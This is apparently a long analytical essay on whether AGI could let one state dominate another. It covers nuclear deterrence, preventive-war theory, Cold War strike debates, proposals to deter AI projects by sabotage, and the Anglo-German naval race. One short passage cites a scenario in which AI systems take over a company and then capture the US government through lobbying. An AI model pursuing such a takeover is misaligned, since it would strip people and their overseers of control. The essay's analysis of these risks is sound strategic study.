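Being much richer or technically superior doesn't automatically let one state control another. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence probably wouldn't allow its owner to invade a nuclear-armed state.

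Fearon notes that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and that there is no reliable defence. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is minuscule. Before 1945 a determined great power could have overrun such a state unless another great power protected it. Today North Korea is fairly secure, and America's thousands of extra warheads haven't helped America stop Pyongyang's weapons programme.

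Fearon compares earlier conflicts between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

To escape this, AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 13 percent. At 99.9 percent each, it is 82 percent, which still leaves the attacker almost one chance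 in five of losing a city or more.

An AI could run simulations, but nobody could check their assumptions against a real case. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be impossible for any computer.

The defender can make an attack harder at modest cost by adding decoys or choosing routes at random, which no intelligence can predict without more information. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. States could also hide weapons in the enemy's country, on the seabed or in remote orbits. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence.

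A cyberattack on the command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon recommends isolating these systems more rigorously from outside networks and using codes printed on paper.

A perfect missile defence is harder still, because missiles can change course unpredictably and decoys can overwhelm the sensors. Even a shield that stopped every missile would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling. Smugglers get large amounts of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Fearon doubts that AGI would detect every smuggled bomb.

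Fearon accepts that AGI would matter in conventional war. Early users might seize or hold disputed land, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders once both sides had it, since attackers have to cross open ground. New weapons would also take time to build and fit into an army's routines, however quickly an AI designed them.

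### Ways around the bomb

Fearon makes a strong case against sudden conquest, and I expect few generals would risk their capital city on a plan they can't test. But the argument doesn't rule out every form of domination. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a leading state that couldn't overpower China might still overpower many others. There are also ways to prevail over a nuclear state without invading it.

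Fearon concedes that a one-sided cyber advantage is possible. If one state could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the other's communications and sensors, its conventional forces would become much stronger, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. He also notes that when both sides can hack, neither can be sure its own systems will work, which may make both more reluctant to start a conflict.

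Gaining a decisive lead through economic growth leaves the nuclear balance intact. North Korea is safe from invasion, but it is poor and has little influence abroad. If Davidson's leader outgrew a rival, that rival might end up in a similar position, its borders secure but nearly everything else owned by the leader. Fearon answers that wealth doesn't give a state control over another government, and that a nuclear state can resist coercion on matters it cares enough about. Both points are true, but a gradual economic decline seems to offer no obvious moment that would justify a nuclear threat.

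A small lead might also be turned into political control. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government from inside rather than fighting it, using AI to help with lobbying and activism, probably after AI systems had taken over the company. Fearon thinks it is fanciful that an AI could persuade huge majorities of anything, and expects propaganda to produce more distrust instead. That distrust would still weaken a rival, but it wouldn't give the attacker control.

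The abilities of a superintelligence are also uncertain. Fearon objects that if people may assume it has any ability the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a fair criticism of how people argue, but it doesn't show that the unknown abilities are harmless. Several of his answers amount to saying that he doesn't see how something could work.

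Time may be the weakest point in Fearon's argument. His countermeasures are cheap compared with a first strike, but building submarines or moving warheads takes years, and a capability ratio could go from 2 to 128 in seven months. His argument holds if, as he assumes, a state has already made its forces hard to find, but a state that waits for warning signs before doing so might be too late.

### Signs that a window is opening

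The first measure to watch is the lead in doublings rather than months. On the American testing centre's scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a gap the centre estimated at eight months, so the leader had been gaining roughly 58 points a month. If the gap in points grew while the lag stayed at eight months, the leader's advantage would be growing.

The most useful figure to track inside the laboratories is how long software takes to become twice as efficient with computing power held fixed. A fall from six months to two would be a serious warning, especially if the laboratory did most of the work itself and published little of it. Sytsma suggests monitoring how quickly countries put AI to use, how much of their income they reinvest in hardware, and how much their models improve through use. Progress along Davidson's route would show in the leading bloc's share of world output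 and in the time robots and factories take to double their own number. He guesses that this doubling would take about a year soon after AGI. A single company that started with $1 trillion of equipment and had nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion would need its equipment to double every month.

The military figures would include the share of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers that one side can track at the same time, the results of interception tests against decoys and manoeuvring missiles, and the time each side needs to repair a hacked command system. Governments keep these figures secret, so a state that feared a disarming strike would mostly have to guess how close its rival was to being able to carry one out.

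## Would a state that fears falling behind attack first?

A state might attack if it expected to lose a lot of power quickly and believed that an attack would succeed without heavy losses. It might do so even if it didn't think its rival was hostile, because it could doubt that the rival would behave as well once it was much stronger, and no court can make a great power keep its promises.

### The promise nobody can make

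War destroys wealth that two states could otherwise share, so governments that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One reason is private information. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders made no real concessions to Japan because they were sure they would win. Japanese leaders knew a great deal about Russian weaknesses, but revealing this would have spoiled their plan of attack.

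Another reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated meetings don't help, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and can't retaliate. This limits how far we can rely on repeated games to predict restraint in AI, since they assume that the victim of cheating can retaliate later.

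A gradual shift in power can give a state a reason to attack first. Both the rising and the declining power would like a guarantee that the rising one won't exploit its future strength. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the guarantee will be worthless once the balance has changed, so the declining power may prefer to fight now. Political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes this preventive motive from the pre-emptive one, in which a state strikes because it sees no choice. German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise, but they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame.

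### How large a shift is too large?

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that this reasoning leads to war when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace preserves.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year. War would give the winner all the benefits for good but destroy a fifth of them. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year to it. If it waits a year and the rival's chance of winning rises from 40 to 45 percent, the rival can insist on what it would expect to get by fighting, 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 a year. That leaves the declining state 0.64, which is better than war. If the rival's chance rises to 70 percent instead, the rival can insist on 0.56, leaving the declining state only 0.44, so it does better by fighting today.

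In general, a patient state prefers war if Δ > *d*/(1−*d*), where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefits that war destroys. With *d* = 0.2, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Powell shows that the gunslingers face the same kind of condition, because one who talks instead of shooting lets his opponent shoot first, which also shifts power.

A small shift in power leaves enough surplus from avoiding war to compensate the state that falls behind, but a large shift doesn't. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think gradual change is safer.

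The length of the shift matters as well as its speed. Krainin (2015) shows that a relatively slow but persistent shift can also cause a preventive war, sometimes after a delay. In the example, suppose the rival gains 5 points every year for eight years, so that its chance of winning reaches 80 percent. With a discount factor of 0.98, eight years of peace followed by a settlement is worth at most 0.46 a year to the declining state, even if the rival hands over everything until the eighth year. Fighting at the start is worth 0.48, so the two can't stay at peace for all eight years. With a discount factor of 0.9, peace could be worth up to 0.72, and the shift doesn't have to cause a war.

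Patience therefore makes preventive war more likely, although it makes restraint easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A president who thinks mainly about the next election has less reason to start a preventive war than a party that plans for decades.

Fast but smooth AI progress could exceed the threshold. In the earlier example, a leader that automates its research seven months before its rival goes from 2.2 times the rival's software efficiency to 128 times. If the chance of winning a war followed the simplest contest formula, with decisiveness 1, the leader's chance would rise 30 points in those seven months, from 69 to 99 percent, without any sudden jump in capability. Software efficiency isn't military strength, though, so the true shift might be much smaller.

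The cost of fighting matters just as much.

| Share of benefits that fighting destroys | Shift in the chance of winning that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2 points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 33% | 50 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

If war would destroy more than half of what the two states are fighting over, no shift in power is large enough to justify it. A full nuclear exchange would surely do that. A secret cyberattack on a data centre would do almost no damage by comparison, so fear of a much smaller shift could justify it. The risk of escalation increases the shift needed. If the cyberattack has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that destroys everything, the expected loss is about 5 percent of what is at stake, and the shift needed to justify the attack is a little over 5 points. The table exaggerates the appeal of sabotage because the model assumes that an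 attack ends the contest permanently, while sabotage usually only delays the rival.

Powell also describes how war can start without any shift in power. If two states have to arm for ever to deter each other, at least one will prefer war once their combined spending on arms exceeds what war would destroy. Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when the Soviet Union had only a small nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A permanent arms race can therefore be dangerous even between perfectly matched states, at least when war seems likely to destroy less than they would spend on arms.

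### The monopoly that America didn't use

The years from 1945 to 1949 come closest to a real test, because only the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was widely expected to build them eventually. Some Americans wanted to act before it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that a realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening Moscow with war to make it accept international control of the bomb.

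Talk of preventive war increased after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. A year later the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for Americans to become "aggressors for peace". The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. President Truman replied in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

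One reason America didn't attack the Soviet Union while only America had nuclear weapons is that, despite its large technological lead, it probably couldn't have won the war. It had roughly nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. A 1949 military study concluded that even a successful atomic offensive against Soviet cities wouldn't by itself force Moscow to surrender, and the Soviet army could have marched into Western Europe in the meantime.

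American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. By the time officials learned of the test, it was too late to prevent the shift in power.

Truman's distaste for preventive war may have mattered too. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that declining authoritarian states had preferred preventive war but that no democracy had ever started one. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Washington justified largely by the weapons Saddam Hussein might acquire, makes the claim about democracies harder to defend.

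### Plans to strike China

In July 1963 President Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy also told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In April 1964 a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. That September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one a month later.

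An attack might well have failed to stop China's first nuclear test. American analysts expected the bomb to use plutonium and thought China didn't yet have enough. It used enriched uranium, which a raid planned around plutonium production would have missed.

The Soviet Union considered a strike on China's nuclear sites in 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack. The Nixon administration made it known that it would object. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb. In September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing's airport, and border talks began the next month. Moscow may only have wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

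These Chinese cases are limited evidence about AI because neither superpower expected China to overtake it within a few years, so neither faced the kind of shift that Powell's condition describes. They do suggest that governments hesitate when they can't find every target or predict the response. Governments have been more willing to attack nuclear programmes in countries without a bomb, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025.

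### Beliefs about AI

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it is or what it can do. Fearon may be right that superintelligence couldn't disarm a nuclear power, but a government could still attack because it believes otherwise.

Mueller also points out that Beijing may not want to attack. It could let the Americans reach AGI first and concentrate on stealing the technology, expecting to put it to better use. An attack would then destroy something China wants to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

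He sorts the ways of averting an attack into three approaches.

The approach he calls "protect and preempt" makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can hide its facilities, harden them, intercept attacks, and spread its computing over many sites, including sites in allied countries. It can also strike an attacker's weapons before the attacker can use them, but that risks starting the war the policy was meant to prevent. Most of these measures cost money up front and slow down AI development. An attacker can still look for unprotected targets, and if it loses almost nothing by trying, even a tiny chance of success may be worth taking.

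"Threaten and respond" relies on retaliation. An attacker couldn't disguise a missile strike on American data centres, and America's nuclear and conventional forces probably deter one already. But a threat to answer minor sabotage with nuclear war isn't believable, and a state that expects to stay anonymous has little to fear from any threat. Mueller thinks a clear public limit makes retaliation more credible but also shows the rival how far it can safely go.

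A strategy of "reassure and reward" makes not attacking more attractive. Mueller notes that Japan's leaders chose a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race might feel similarly. To reassure them, Washington could share technology or be more open about what it is building. Such rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, because either side can break its promise once it has received its reward.

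A state can't fully pursue all of these approaches at once. Openness reassures a rival but shows it where to strike, and the forces needed for retaliation look threatening. Mueller favours measures that avoid these trade-offs, such as backup facilities and a better ability to trace cyberattacks. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but concedes that the government has little influence on this subject compared with companies that need to excite investors.

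### Deterrence by sabotage

The most prominent proposal for using the threat of attack is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that each could sabotage the other's project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none should make an all-out attempt at a monopoly. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

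A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, describes this as essentially Fearon's commitment problem. A country with superintelligence might become strong enough to ignore any treaty it had signed, so its rivals can't rely on its assurances. They fear this inability to make binding promises more than the technology itself. The post suggests that better lie detection might help, as might an AI designed to refuse to help its own country dominate others. The second idea works only if rivals can check that the owner hasn't retrained the AI. Otherwise, they would again have to rely on the owner's assurances.

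Mueller had already discussed the proposal in March 2025, in a commentary with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr. They objected that a threat to answer sabotage with sabotage may not deter a state that is losing, because it might willingly give up its own AI programme to destroy the leader's. The proposal can therefore deter the leader from going too far, but it may also tempt the follower to strike early.

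Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt that a state could see its rival's AI progress clearly enough, or disrupt it reliably enough, for the threat of sabotage to work like nuclear deterrence. AI progress is ambiguous, unlike a nuclear attack, and a state may recover from sabotage in months, so the threat is much weaker than that of nuclear retaliation. Sabotaging an open-weight model is pointless once people have downloaded it, so the chips that would train the next one are a better target.

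In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Wildeford and Delaney on this point, and a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. They add that politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about its other dangers but also less likely to start a war over it.

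The same RAND paper, as Mueller cites it, also raises the possibility that a state that already had AGI might attack to keep its rivals from getting it. The leader could fear a follower's rapid progress as much as the follower fears the leader's. American export controls already serve the same purpose without violence by slowing China down while the United States is ahead.

### What would count as too much?

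A state that planned to attack if its rival made too much progress in AI would have trouble deciding how much was too much. Nuclear programmes have a clear threshold in the first test explosion, and American officials in 1964 could debate whether to act before China reached it. Each new AI model, however, is only a little better than the one before. A government that accepted last month's model would struggle to justify a war over this month's, even to its own generals.

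Gradual progress helps keep the peace from one month to the next, since waiting always looks better than fighting over a small step. But it doesn't protect against the accumulated shift that Krainin describes. A state could wait sensibly every year and find after eight years that it had lost more than it would have in a war. Eisenhower's letter raised the idea of starting a war at "the most propitious moment", but when progress is gradual, a state can't tell when that moment has come.

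Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if it were evident that a rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion, improving themselves faster and faster. They compare this to the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. But outsiders would probably learn about the acceleration late. By then the leader might be able to defend itself or have copied its models somewhere safe.

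A frightened government is therefore more likely to react to something conspicuous, such as a spectacular demonstration or a spy's report, than to a measured level of capability. After Sputnik in 1957, Americans who believed they were falling behind responded by building missiles, which is some evidence that fear of losing a race leads to a bigger race more often than to an attack. Iraq is a more worrying precedent. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose work is discussed in Political Violence at a Glance, argue that the most dangerous shifts in power usually come from a state's own decision to arm. Rivals that can see the programme can deter it by threatening to attack, but rivals that can't may attack a programme that doesn't exist, as the United States did in 2003. AI is closer to the second case, because it is easier to find a data centre than to tell what it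 is being used for.

Something other than AI progress might also trigger an attack. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Mueller notes that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken its enemy, whether or not anyone thought the enemy was about to win the race.

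## How did the Anglo-German naval race end, and where do arms races usually lead?

Britain won its naval race with Germany before the First World War, mainly because it could pay for more and better battleships. After 1912 the German government gave its army priority over its navy, but the two countries still went to war in 1914. This race is the closest historical match for an AI race without a finish line. It lasted about fifteen years, each side could count the other's ships, the ships improved almost every year, and no particular number of them would have settled the contest.

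### Tirpitz's plan

In 1897 Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, the incoming German navy secretary, wrote that England was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. The Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed a navy law in 1898. A second law in 1900 doubled the planned number of battleships from 19 to 38, and amendments followed in 1906, 1908 and 1912.

Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships, the biggest warships, for every three British ones, according to *The Making of a Naval Race*, historian Dirk Bönker's encyclopedia article for 1914-1918-Online. He hoped that war with a fleet this size would be so damaging that Britain would instead accept Germany as an equal world power. According to Seligmann (2016), Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be certain of beating 60 German ones, and Tirpitz thought it could neither pay for that many nor find the crews.

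Tirpitz's plan assumed that the two navies would compete only over the number of battleships, as Matthew Seligmann explains in *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016). Tirpitz expected Britain to keep many of its ships in distant colonies. German ships only had to fight in the North Sea, so they could have a shorter range, less room for the crew and smaller guns. Germany's conscripts cost less than Britain's career sailors. Battleship design had changed little since 1894, so he thought prices would stay fairly steady.

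### The Dreadnought

Britain upset this last assumption in 1906, when it launched HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship with turbine engines and a main battery of big guns all of one size. The new ship made older battleships, soon called "pre-dreadnoughts", less valuable, and Britain owned more of these than anyone else.

Nathaniel Barnaby, who directed British warship design in the 1880s, thought that the country with the largest fleet should react to other countries' inventions rather than hasten them, because it lost the most when ships became obsolete. Admiral John Fisher, who became the navy's professional head in 1904, disagreed. British yards built more ships than any other country's, and did so faster, so Britain could replace an outdated fleet before its rivals could. Fisher liked to wait until a rival had committed itself to a design and then order something much better, a tactic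 he called "plunging".

After the jump in 1906, battleships grew steadily. Eight years later, the Queen Elizabeth class was almost 80 percent heavier than the Dreadnought. The most expensive ship in the class cost £3.01 million, compared with £1.78 million for the Dreadnought. The price of a German battleship rose from 24 million marks for the last designs before the Dreadnought to 45 million for the newest ships at the start of the war. Germany also had to dredge its shallow harbours and widen the Kiel Canal, which linked its Baltic and North Sea ports.

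British naval spending rose by 32 percent, from £36.8 million in 1904–5 to £48.7 million in 1913–14. Germany's rose by 105 percent, from 233 million marks in 1905 to 479 million in 1914. At about 20 marks to the pound, Germany was still spending only half as much as Britain.

A follower might hope to gain from a reset like this because it wipes out part of the leader's head start, and Germany probably did gain something. Bönker counts 45 British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster capital ships with thinner armour) in service or under construction at the outbreak of war, and 26 German ones. Tirpitz's ratio required 30, so Germany was only four short. But the fleet won no concessions from Britain, and Germany was finding it hard to afford.

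### Eight ships instead of four

In 1908 Germany increased its orders from three new capital ships a year to four. Britain's Liberal government, which wanted to spend money on social programmes, ordered two that year. Early in 1909 the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the British navy, suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its published schedule. It asked for six ships, while Winston Churchill and other ministers who wanted to limit spending offered four. The cabinet proposed four, with four more if necessary, and after a public campaign for more ships it ordered all eight.

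Germany had placed some orders early, but the extra ships the Admiralty feared never appeared. As with the American missile gap fifty years later, officials could count a rival's current weapons fairly well but misjudged how many it would have in three years.

The table lists the capital ships in each year's building programme, leaving out those that Britain's dominions and colonies paid for.

| Year | Britain | Germany |
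|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 |
| 1914 (planned) | 4 | 2 |

From 1909 to 1913 Britain ordered 27 ships and Germany 17, close to the Admiralty's target of a 60 percent margin.

### Why Germany fell behind

To pay for the ships and old-age pensions, the British government raised taxes on high incomes, inheritances and land in the People's Budget of 1909, which caused a constitutional crisis. Germany's central government had no comparable source of money. It relied mostly on customs duties and consumption taxes, and the landowners who dominated its politics resisted paying more.

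Germany also had long land borders with France and Russia. A confrontation with France over Morocco in 1911 nearly led to war and drew attention to weaknesses in the German army. The navy law of 1912 was the last large increase for the fleet. It added few ships but 15,000 officers and men, to keep about four-fifths of the navy ready for war all year. The navy then couldn't find enough engineers and petty officers. In 1913 Tirpitz prepared another law to speed up building, but the chancellor and the treasury made him drop it. Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the chancellor, wrote in 1914 that the English would always be able to build twice as much as Germany.

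Britain also had more at stake. It was an island that imported much of its food, so losing control of the sea could have meant losing a war, while Germany could survive with a small navy. Fearon compared conflict between nuclear powers to an auction that the more determined side can win. The naval race was similar, except that the more determined side, Britain, was also the richer one.

Tirpitz might have done better with other weapons. Rear Admiral Edmond Slade, a former head of British naval intelligence, had little fear of German battleships but worried that Germany would arm merchant ships and attack British trade around the world. Tirpitz spent as little on this as he could, and Seligmann judges that he could hardly have done more to help Britain.

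### Talks that failed

Germany wanted to stop ships from getting bigger, and in 1908 Tirpitz asked through an intermediary whether Britain would agree to limit the size of ships and guns. Fisher replied, "Tell him I'll see him d—d first." A limit on size would have spared Germany the expense that Fisher wanted to impose on it.

In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, the British wanted a large cut in German shipbuilding, and neither got what it wanted. Bönker thinks none of the arms talks could have succeeded, because neither side would accept a disadvantage and Tirpitz could veto any German concession.

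A month later Churchill, by then the minister in charge of the navy, proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany skipped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would skip its five. The Kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Churchill repeated the idea twice in 1913, the second time claiming that a year's pause would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years (Maurer 2014).

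The proposed naval holiday would have preserved Britain's lead almost exactly. Taking five ships from Britain's 45 and three from Germany's 26 leaves 40 and 23, which changes the ratio from 1.73 to 1.74. A country content with its position could accept that, but Germany's naval leaders still hoped to improve theirs. They suspected a trick, and Tirpitz feared the Reichstag might like the idea. In Britain, the Conservatives, senior diplomats and King George V also opposed it.

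Maurer believes that Churchill meant the offer seriously, while Bönker dismisses the talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Churchill admitted in May 1914 that he expected no agreement, and Maurer thinks he also saw that a German refusal would help him answer Liberals who objected to naval spending. Churchill wanted to visit the Kiel regatta that June to propose the holiday again, along with limits on ship size and mutual inspections, but the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, stopped him from going.

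Britain and Germany came closest to a settlement through an unwritten understanding. David Stevenson, introducing the pre-1914 section of the collection by Mahnken and colleagues, says that the two countries were tacitly coming to accept a ratio of three British capital ships to two German ones. They did so once Germany could no longer afford to challenge that ratio.

### Did the race cause the war?

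Historians largely agree that Britain won the race, but they disagree about how much it contributed to the war. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980) treats the German fleet as one of the main reasons Britain and Germany became enemies. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) gives the fleet a much smaller role, arguing that Britain drew closer to France and Russia mainly because they could threaten its empire.

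Some revisionists go further and argue that British admirals worried more about French and Russian cruisers than about German battleships. Seligmann finds this hard to believe. Japan destroyed most of Russia's fleet in 1904 and 1905, and British naval intelligence had been studying the German threat since the start of the century. By August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships, and he says it stationed all of them facing Germany.

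The dates support parts of both positions. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, but Bönker thinks Germany became the main influence on British naval planning only after 1906. If so, the naval race can't explain the first agreement, though it could still have helped turn that colonial bargain into something closer to an alliance. In 1912 Britain concentrated its battleships in the North Sea while France moved its own to the Mediterranean, which left many British ministers feeling obliged to defend the French coast. Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, accepts that the race indirectly made Britain more likely to join a European war by deepening its hostility towards Germany.

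Germany's defeat in the race may have been more dangerous than the race itself. For years Tirpitz had argued against provoking a war, because he needed about two decades of peace to finish his fleet. According to Seligmann's chapter in Mahnken and colleagues, he abandoned this caution once he saw that he had lost. In October 1913 he said it was more honourable for a great nation to fight for its highest aim, even at the risk of ruin, than to meekly give up its future.

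The German navy also had a reason to prefer war soon. The wider Kiel Canal would be ready in the summer of 1914, and new British ships would increase Britain's lead from 1915. A challenger that is falling behind can have this kind of motive for preventive war, and war did break out between those dates. But the crisis began with an assassination in the Balkans, and the German army's fear of Russia influenced Berlin's decisions far more than Tirpitz's timetable did. Bönker seems right that the race didn't cause the decision for war, but that it left Britain and Germany hostile and its outcome added to the German elite's panic about losing their place as a world power.

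### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel with AI is the lead in industrial capacity. Britain could make its own fleet obsolete because it had the yards to build another, and America's much larger stock of compute might let it survive a similar upset, such as a new training method that makes existing models worthless. Fisher's strategy also shows that a state can use continuous improvement against its rivals. Germany had to pay for each step from a smaller budget and eventually stopped trying to keep up, whereas the argument for balance depends on followers keeping up when progress comes in small steps.

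An AI follower usually pays less than the leader, though. Falling prices and distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, let Chinese companies reproduce last year's capabilities for a fraction of the original cost. Britain's naval rivals had no similar way to copy a battleship cheaply. Plunging would work poorly against an AI follower unless each new generation also needed far more chips, which followers can't copy.

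Ships were also easier to count than AI models. A battleship usually took two years or more to build, in a yard that a naval attaché could visit, so rival governments had time to respond. Data centres are the closest equivalent today, but a company can train a model in months without telling anyone.

Experts disagreed about quality even when comparing ships. In June 1914 Churchill calculated that Britain's newest ships could fire almost four times the weight of shells that Germany's newest could. Admiral John Jellicoe compared the ships' displacement instead and warned that it was "highly dangerous" to consider British ships superior. Two years later, at the Battle of Jutland, three British battlecruisers blew up under German fire.

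The British and German fleets faced each other across a single sea, so one ratio measured their relative strength and both sides could tacitly settle on it. AI matters in hacking, weapons, factories and science, and a country can lead in one and trail in another. That makes total defeat less likely, but also makes it harder for either side to recognise an acceptable balance.

Private firms mattered in the naval race too. Krupp, the German steel and arms company, campaigned for a larger fleet alongside pressure groups called navy leagues. But governments ordered and paid for the ships, so the race slowed when Berlin changed its priorities. American AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, and they compete with one another as well as with China, so they would probably keep racing even if Washington lost interest.

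### Arms races and war in the statistics

One case can't show where arms races usually lead, so since the 1970s political scientists have counted disputes between states and checked how many turned into wars.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. To identify arms races, he fitted a curve to each major power's military spending and estimated how fast it was rising before the dispute. He multiplied the two sides' rates so that the result would be high only if both were arming quickly. Two countries whose budgets each grow by 10 percent a year score 100.

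Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, could not reproduce this result. Multiplying the two sides' growth rates can still count a one-sided build-up as a race, since 50 percent on one side and 2 percent on the other gives the same product as 10 percent on both. Wallace had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries, which supplied most of the wars in his sample. Diehl combined such cases and counted a race only if both sides' spending had grown by at least 8 percent a year over the three years before the dispute. Among 86 disputes from 1816 to 1970, he found no clear relationship between arms races and war.

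Sample (1997) tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* by testing different measures of arms races on different sets of disputes. Arms races had a positive and statistically significant link to war in every combination, and leaving out the doubtful pairs from the world wars changed the results little. The last row of the table uses Diehl's measure on the largest set of disputes.

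| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The last two rows differ less than they seem to. In both, about a quarter of disputes during arms races ended in war. Diehl had only 12 such disputes, too few to tell a real difference from chance. More than half of the wars in Sample's data had no arms race before them.

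Whether the Anglo-German naval race passes Wallace's test can depend as much on the years chosen as on the formula. Between 1904 and 1914, British naval spending grew by about 3 percent a year and German naval spending by about 8, which gives a score of about 26 when the method is applied to naval budgets alone. But Maurer reports that from 1908 to 1912 the German naval budget practically doubled and Britain's rose by over 40 percent, which gives a score of more than 150.

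All three studies also leave out disputes that never happened. Suppose that ten pairs of rivals without an arms race have 20 disputes, while ten pairs with one have only 10 because the arms race deterred the rest. If 2 disputes in each group become wars, counting only disputes makes the arms race seem to double the risk of war, from 10 to 20 percent, even though both groups have the same number of wars.

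Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found more disputes and more wars during the races, whereas there should have been fewer disputes if arming deterred rivals. This is the strongest statistical evidence against the idea that matching a rival's arms keeps the peace.

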